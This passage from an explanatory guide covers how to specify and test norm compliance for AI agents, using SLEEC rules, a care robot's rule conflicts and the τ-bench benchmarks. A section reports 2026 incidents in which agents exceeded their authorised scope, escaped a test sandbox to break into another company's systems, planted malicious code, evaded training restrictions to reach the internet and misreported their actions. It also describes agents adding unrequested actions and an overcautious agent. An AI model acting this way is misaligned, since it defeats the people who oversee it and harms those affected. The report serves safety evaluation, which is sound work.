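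The authorisation test leaves the file unlocked because, if a lock kept the agent out, a clean log would be evidence only that the lock works. In daily use, the file should stay locked. The refusal test includes harmless instructions because an agent that refused everything would otherwise pass.

Each test also needs many runs, since an agent built on a language model may handle the same case differently each time. An agent that mishandles one letter in a hundred has an 82% chance of getting through twenty runs without a mistake (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A tester needs about 300 faultless runs to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At forty letters an hour, even a 1% error rate would mean a bad letter every two and a half hours on average.

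### From principles to SLEEC rules

Most of these tests need a written rule to test against. SLEEC is one method for producing such rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), SLEEC rules specify how a system should respond to particular circumstances and do not determine its overall goals. The discharge agent's goal of getting patients home would therefore come from elsewhere, and a SLEEC rule would cover what to do when a patient hasn't consented to a letter.

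*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages. Developers list what the agent can do, work out rules with the people concerned, check the rules for faults, build the agent, and verify that it follows the rules. The list of capabilities comes first because it determines which norms matter. For example, a camera lets a care robot notice a fall, but it also raises privacy questions for everyone in the room. Norms can also call for new capabilities. If a robot can tell that a patient is unwell, it should also have a way to call for help.

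The rules come from a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. They first choose the principles that apply, such as respect for autonomy. Since no sensor can measure autonomy, they then look for a proxy, something the agent can observe or do that stands in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy might be the user's assent, which a robot can detect through voice recognition. Finally, they write rules that connect these proxies to the agent's actions.

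A proxy can leave out much of the principle it stands for. A patient who mumbles "fine" because she wants to be left alone has assented, but she has hardly exercised her autonomy. It also matters who writes the rules. Townsend and colleagues want rule writers to imagine not knowing their own position, and they cite experiments in which people who did so more often chose principles that favoured the worst-off. That is a reason to use the exercise, but it can't replace involving patients in writing the rules.

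A SLEEC rule has the same "when, then, unless" form as the medication rules that Townsend and colleagues wrote for their care robot. The trigger is an event the agent watches for, sometimes combined with a condition it can check, and the response can have a deadline. A rule for the ward might look like this:

when DischargeConfirmed then SendFullLetter within 12 hours
unless (not patientConsents) then SendShortLetter within 12 hours

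People who can't program can read such a rule and object to it, but the order of the exceptions needs care. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why. A second exception has it open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. When both exceptions apply, the last one wins, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is undressed and highly distressed. If the two exceptions were swapped, it would keep them closed. The order therefore determines whether dignity or distress takes priority, and the rule writers may not notice that they have made this choice.

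Some earlier formal versions of the rules treated "unless" as "or", which leads to logical inconsistencies, according to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gave the rules a precise logical form so that standard reasoning software already available on robot platforms can work with them.

### Checking the rules of a care robot

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot from a project called ALMI, a mobile machine with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It fetches ingredients and gives reminders while the user cooks pasta, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. The project chose these two uses together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Three of the robot's rules are:

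| Rule | Trigger | Response | Deadline | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user | 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support | 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | The user is lying on the floor | Call emergency support | 4 minutes | If the user doesn't assent, make no call for 4 minutes |

Each rule looks sensible by itself, but the set may have faults, which developers can look for with two kinds of tool. The first, SLEEC-TK, translates the rules into a model of events and clock ticks, and a program then explores the orders in which the events can occur. SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs to look for conflicts, where no agent could always obey both, and redundancy, where obeying one always means obeying the other. If the ward had one rule to write to the family within 12 hours of a discharge decision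 and another to do so within 24 hours, the second would be redundant. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but somebody may later change one and forget the other.

The second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into logic and searches for a course of events that satisfies all of them. If there is none, it produces a proof showing which rules cause the conflict. It can also detect that a set is insufficient, because the rules permit something the developers want to prevent, or over-restrictive, because they rule out something the agent is meant to do. For these last two checks, people have to specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the agent's purposes, so the tool can't find a gap that nobody thought to describe.

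The first tool found a conflict between the robot's rules R2 and R3. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and tells the robot not to call anybody. R3 forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot must break one of the rules. Calinescu and colleagues say this happens if the alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall, but that window is slightly too wide given the four-minute ban in their table. If the alarm went off at 12:02:30, the robot could obey both rules by waiting until 12:04 to call, although that delay would be undesirable.

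They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, because R2 always allows two minutes for the call, but a user's refusal then counts for only one minute. After that, the robot may call, though no rule requires it to. A person who has slipped and doesn't want an ambulance loses three minutes of protection, even though there is usually no fire. It would be better to add an exception for the smoke alarm to R3. The robot could then report a fire at once, and refusals would still last the full time when the alarm isn't sounding.

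LEGOS-SLEEC found a more serious fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so R3 forbids the robot from calling for help for the people who need it most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent. To follow it, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user answers. The revised rule could still block a call for someone confused by low blood sugar, because she may well answer "no" and would count as responsive.

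Similar mistakes can return when developers turn the rules into software. Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot enforces the revised rule with a guardrail, which blocks the emergency call unless the user assents or something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. Read literally, that would again leave the unconscious person without help. It also gives the smoke alarm a priority that the revised rule doesn't mention. They may only have been summarising loosely, but a programmer working from the summary would build a robot that doesn't follow the revised rule.

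The last stage compares a model of the agent's design with the rules. In the example, the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish what it is doing before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool returns a sequence of events that breaks R3, in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls, abandons the task after three minutes, and calls for help after five minutes instead of four. The engineers can see from this what to fix, and an ordinary test might never have included a fall at that moment.

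Such a proof covers only the design and assumes that the robot detects a fall when one happens, which depends on cameras and trained recognition. The discharge agent would have the same difficulty telling whether a sentence reveals a medical condition. Calinescu and colleagues also point out a mismatch in timing, since people may renew consent over days or weeks while an agent makes decisions in fractions of a second. Somebody has to decide how often the agent should check that the consent still holds. The ward's rule above doesn't require it to check again just before sending.

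Conflicts between rules can also depend on a particular combination of facts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example from a system that monitors vital signs. Two of the system's rules conflict when a high-risk user asks it to stop monitoring, asks for privacy, and does not consent to it alerting anyone else. A team could easily miss this conflict when discussing the rules.

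Calinescu and colleagues say that developers should cancel the agent if a fault can't be repaired or the group can't agree on the rules, and they regard cancellation as a good result. A supplier that has already spent the money may disagree, so the hospital should make sure that someone other than the supplier can stop the project.

### How language models handle obligations

The care robot's rules have a few triggers and responses. A language model can read a policy in ordinary English, so the policy doesn't have to be translated into a formal language, but it is harder to predict how the agent will interpret it.

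Words that express obligation can mislead language models. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether people in everyday situations were under an obligation. When the description contained a phrase such as "must" or "ought to", the models judged that over 90% of the situations involved an obligation, including ones that did not. Giving the models examples and having them reason before answering reduced the bias.

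Newer models may do better, but the hospital should test whether its agent can tell when "must" imposes a duty, because people at work often use the word without imposing one. If a nurse says the letters must go out before six, she probably wants to go home. An agent that took her remark as an obligation could weigh it against the privacy rule.

### Following a written policy with a customer on the line

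An agent that can interpret a policy won't necessarily act on it. The best-known tests of whether agents act on policies are the τ-bench family, developed by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. In the original 2024 version, an agent works for a shop or an airline and has a written policy, a database and tools for changing the database. A second language model plays the customer.

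In those tests, only the agent could act, while the customer just talked. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for a phone company, where both can act. The agent can look up a customer's account and enable roaming, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone. The agent therefore has to find out what the customer sees and explain what to do. Barres and colleagues built 2,285 such tasks by combining small faults, and selected 114 for the benchmark.

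In tests by Barres and colleagues, GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time, solved 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks but only 34% of the phone tasks. The other three models solved about half of the phone tasks. To find out why, the researchers ran the tasks again with no customer, letting the agent operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1 then solved 18 percentage points more, and o4-mini solved 25 points more. These models evidently lost a good part of their ability when they had to work through a customer. With a customer involved, the success rate also fell almost to zero for tasks that needed more than seven actions.

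Agents generally did slightly better when Barres and colleagues replaced the policy with one that spelled out the steps for each kind of fault. But agents that had already received the complete solution did worse with the detailed policy than with the original, perhaps because the two sets of directions confused them.

The simulated customers also made mistakes. In a sample of conversations, 12% of the shop customers and 13% of the airline customers made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task, compared with 6% of the phone customers. Because these mistakes could cause an agent to fail, small differences between scores on the older tests mean little.

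Agents have since become much better at the phone tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent ranking from 2026, lists two models with the top score of 99.1%. At that level, the benchmark can no longer distinguish good agents from very good ones.

The phone tasks count as solved if the phone is in the right state at the end, for example if it has a connection, so 99.1% is not a rate of compliance. An agent that looked through another customer's account along the way could still get full marks. For the ward, this would be like judging the agent by whether the family knew about the insulin, without asking how they found out. Some newer tests do check how the agent completes a task. AutomationBench-AA, run by Artificial Analysis, scores the share of a task's objectives that an agent completes in business software without breaking any guardrails.

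### When the agent has to find the policy

In most organisations, the rules are spread over hundreds of documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* simulates this with a fictional bank that has 698 documents on its products and internal procedures. The agent has to search for the rules during the conversation. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

In one task, a customer disputes a payment and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to discover that the policies on these two requests affect each other, handle the requests in the right order, and later refuse when the customer claims something that contradicts the policy.

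When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model solved 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt. Even when the agent received the relevant documents directly and did not have to search for them, the best result was only about 40%, so most of the failures came from applying the rules or carrying out the steps. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that most organisations that deploy agents are in a similar position, since their internal knowledge was never part of a model's training data.

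The scores have risen here as well. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which covers the same bank, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%. The two organisations may have set up the test differently, so the exact gain is uncertain. Even so, the best agents now do better when they have to find the documents than the best agents did in March when they were given them, although the current ones still fail about half of the tasks.

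A hospital also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. The τ-bench tests measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k separate attempts. For GPT-5.5, pass^1 is 37.4% and pass^4 is 20.6%. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, pass^4 would be 0.374⁴, or about 2%. The actual figure is much higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The hospital could therefore find out which discharges the agent handles reliably and give it only those.

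Sierra also describes the typical failures. Weaker agents search once at the start and don't search again when the customer mentions something new, such as a medical emergency, that makes another procedure relevant. Many agents also carry out the right actions and then add others that seem helpful but the customer never agreed to. In one case, an agent that should only have ordered a replacement card also filed a fraud dispute. The discharge agent would make the same mistake if it sent the family a good letter and then, unasked, sent a copy to the patient's employer to explain her absence.

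These tests measure compliance and competence together, so an agent that miscalculates a fee fails in the same way as one that ignores a prohibition. Sierra also corrected tasks in the older tests when it released τ³-bench, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

### Agents that exceeded their authorisation in 2026

In 2026, more capable agents overstepped their authorisation in ways that were much harder to put right than an unwanted fraud dispute, which a bank can withdraw. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports.

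In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

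Jain described a trade-off between making an agent push through obstacles and keeping it within its permitted scope. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI finds this balance difficult, and the new model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. To an agent, a missing permission can look much like any other obstacle. When the patient's file doesn't open, the discharge agent should try again if the network is down but stop if it lacks authorisation. Training that rewards only finished letters doesn't teach it to tell these cases apart.

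The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated environments. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. The figure was 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Some of these attacks happened even though the instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope.

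The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it treated the tests as a possible simulation. A hospital therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often an agent would overstep in ordinary work. The model's reasoning is more informative. The model sometimes identified an action as out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

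The second excuse is that anything not forbidden is authorised. Colleagues can usually work that way because they share a good idea of what nobody would want. For an agent with access to patient records, the hospital should instead list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. The institute's instructions already did this and the model still broke them, so the hospital must also enforce the list with access controls that the agent can't change.

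Monitoring is a weaker protection. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September, when another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to train without internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. An alarm after 15 minutes can limit the damage from a long intrusion, but it would come too late to stop the discharge agent from sending a letter, which takes only a second.

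The misreporting is just as relevant to the ward, because it means the hospital can't rely on the agent's own account for any of the seven tests.

### Why a compliant agent may still make a poor team

An agent could pass all seven tests and still leave the ward worse off. Suppose it never breaks a rule because it phones the nurse whenever it has the slightest doubt. Its letters are all correct, but the nurse spends the night answering its calls.

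Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, therefore assess the team as a whole. They started from properties that people commonly associate with effective human teams, and asked 50 researchers in hybrid intelligence how well these properties suit teams that include AI systems. The researchers considered the following important, among others:

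- Boundedness: it is clear who belongs to the team.
- Interdependence: the members need one another's work.
- Competency: the members have the skills that the task requires.
- Purposefulness: the team has a clear aim.
- Initiative: members act without waiting to be told.
- Normativity: the team has norms of conduct.
- Effectiveness: the team achieves what it sets out to do.

Coaching, rewards and recognition carried over less well, because people and AI systems are too different. A nurse may work better after praise from the doctor, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to reward the discharge agent for a good letter.

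Compliance with norms falls mostly under normativity, which is only one item on the list, and it can interfere with other items. The agent that rings the nurse all night gives up its initiative to stay safe. Interdependence can fail even when nobody breaks a rule, as when the agent and the pharmacist both check the address on every letter and each assumes the other is checking the dose. An agent might also tell the family about the discharge on time, as the rule requires, but not mention that the only pharmacy in their village closes at noon.

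In the phone-support tests, the same models did much worse when they had to work through a customer, which is some quantitative evidence for judging the team separately from the agent. They also tended to do worse with a simulated customer who knew little about technology than with one who used a phone every day at work. A hospital that tested its agent only with its own IT staff would probably get too favourable a result.

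The quality model is based on what researchers in the field consider important. This is a reasonable way to decide what to look at, but it doesn't show that teams with these properties look after patients better. The hospital could learn more by running the ward with the agent for some weeks and without it for others, then comparing how many letters were late or disclosed too much, how many families rang because they didn't know what to do, and how long the nurse spent on discharges.
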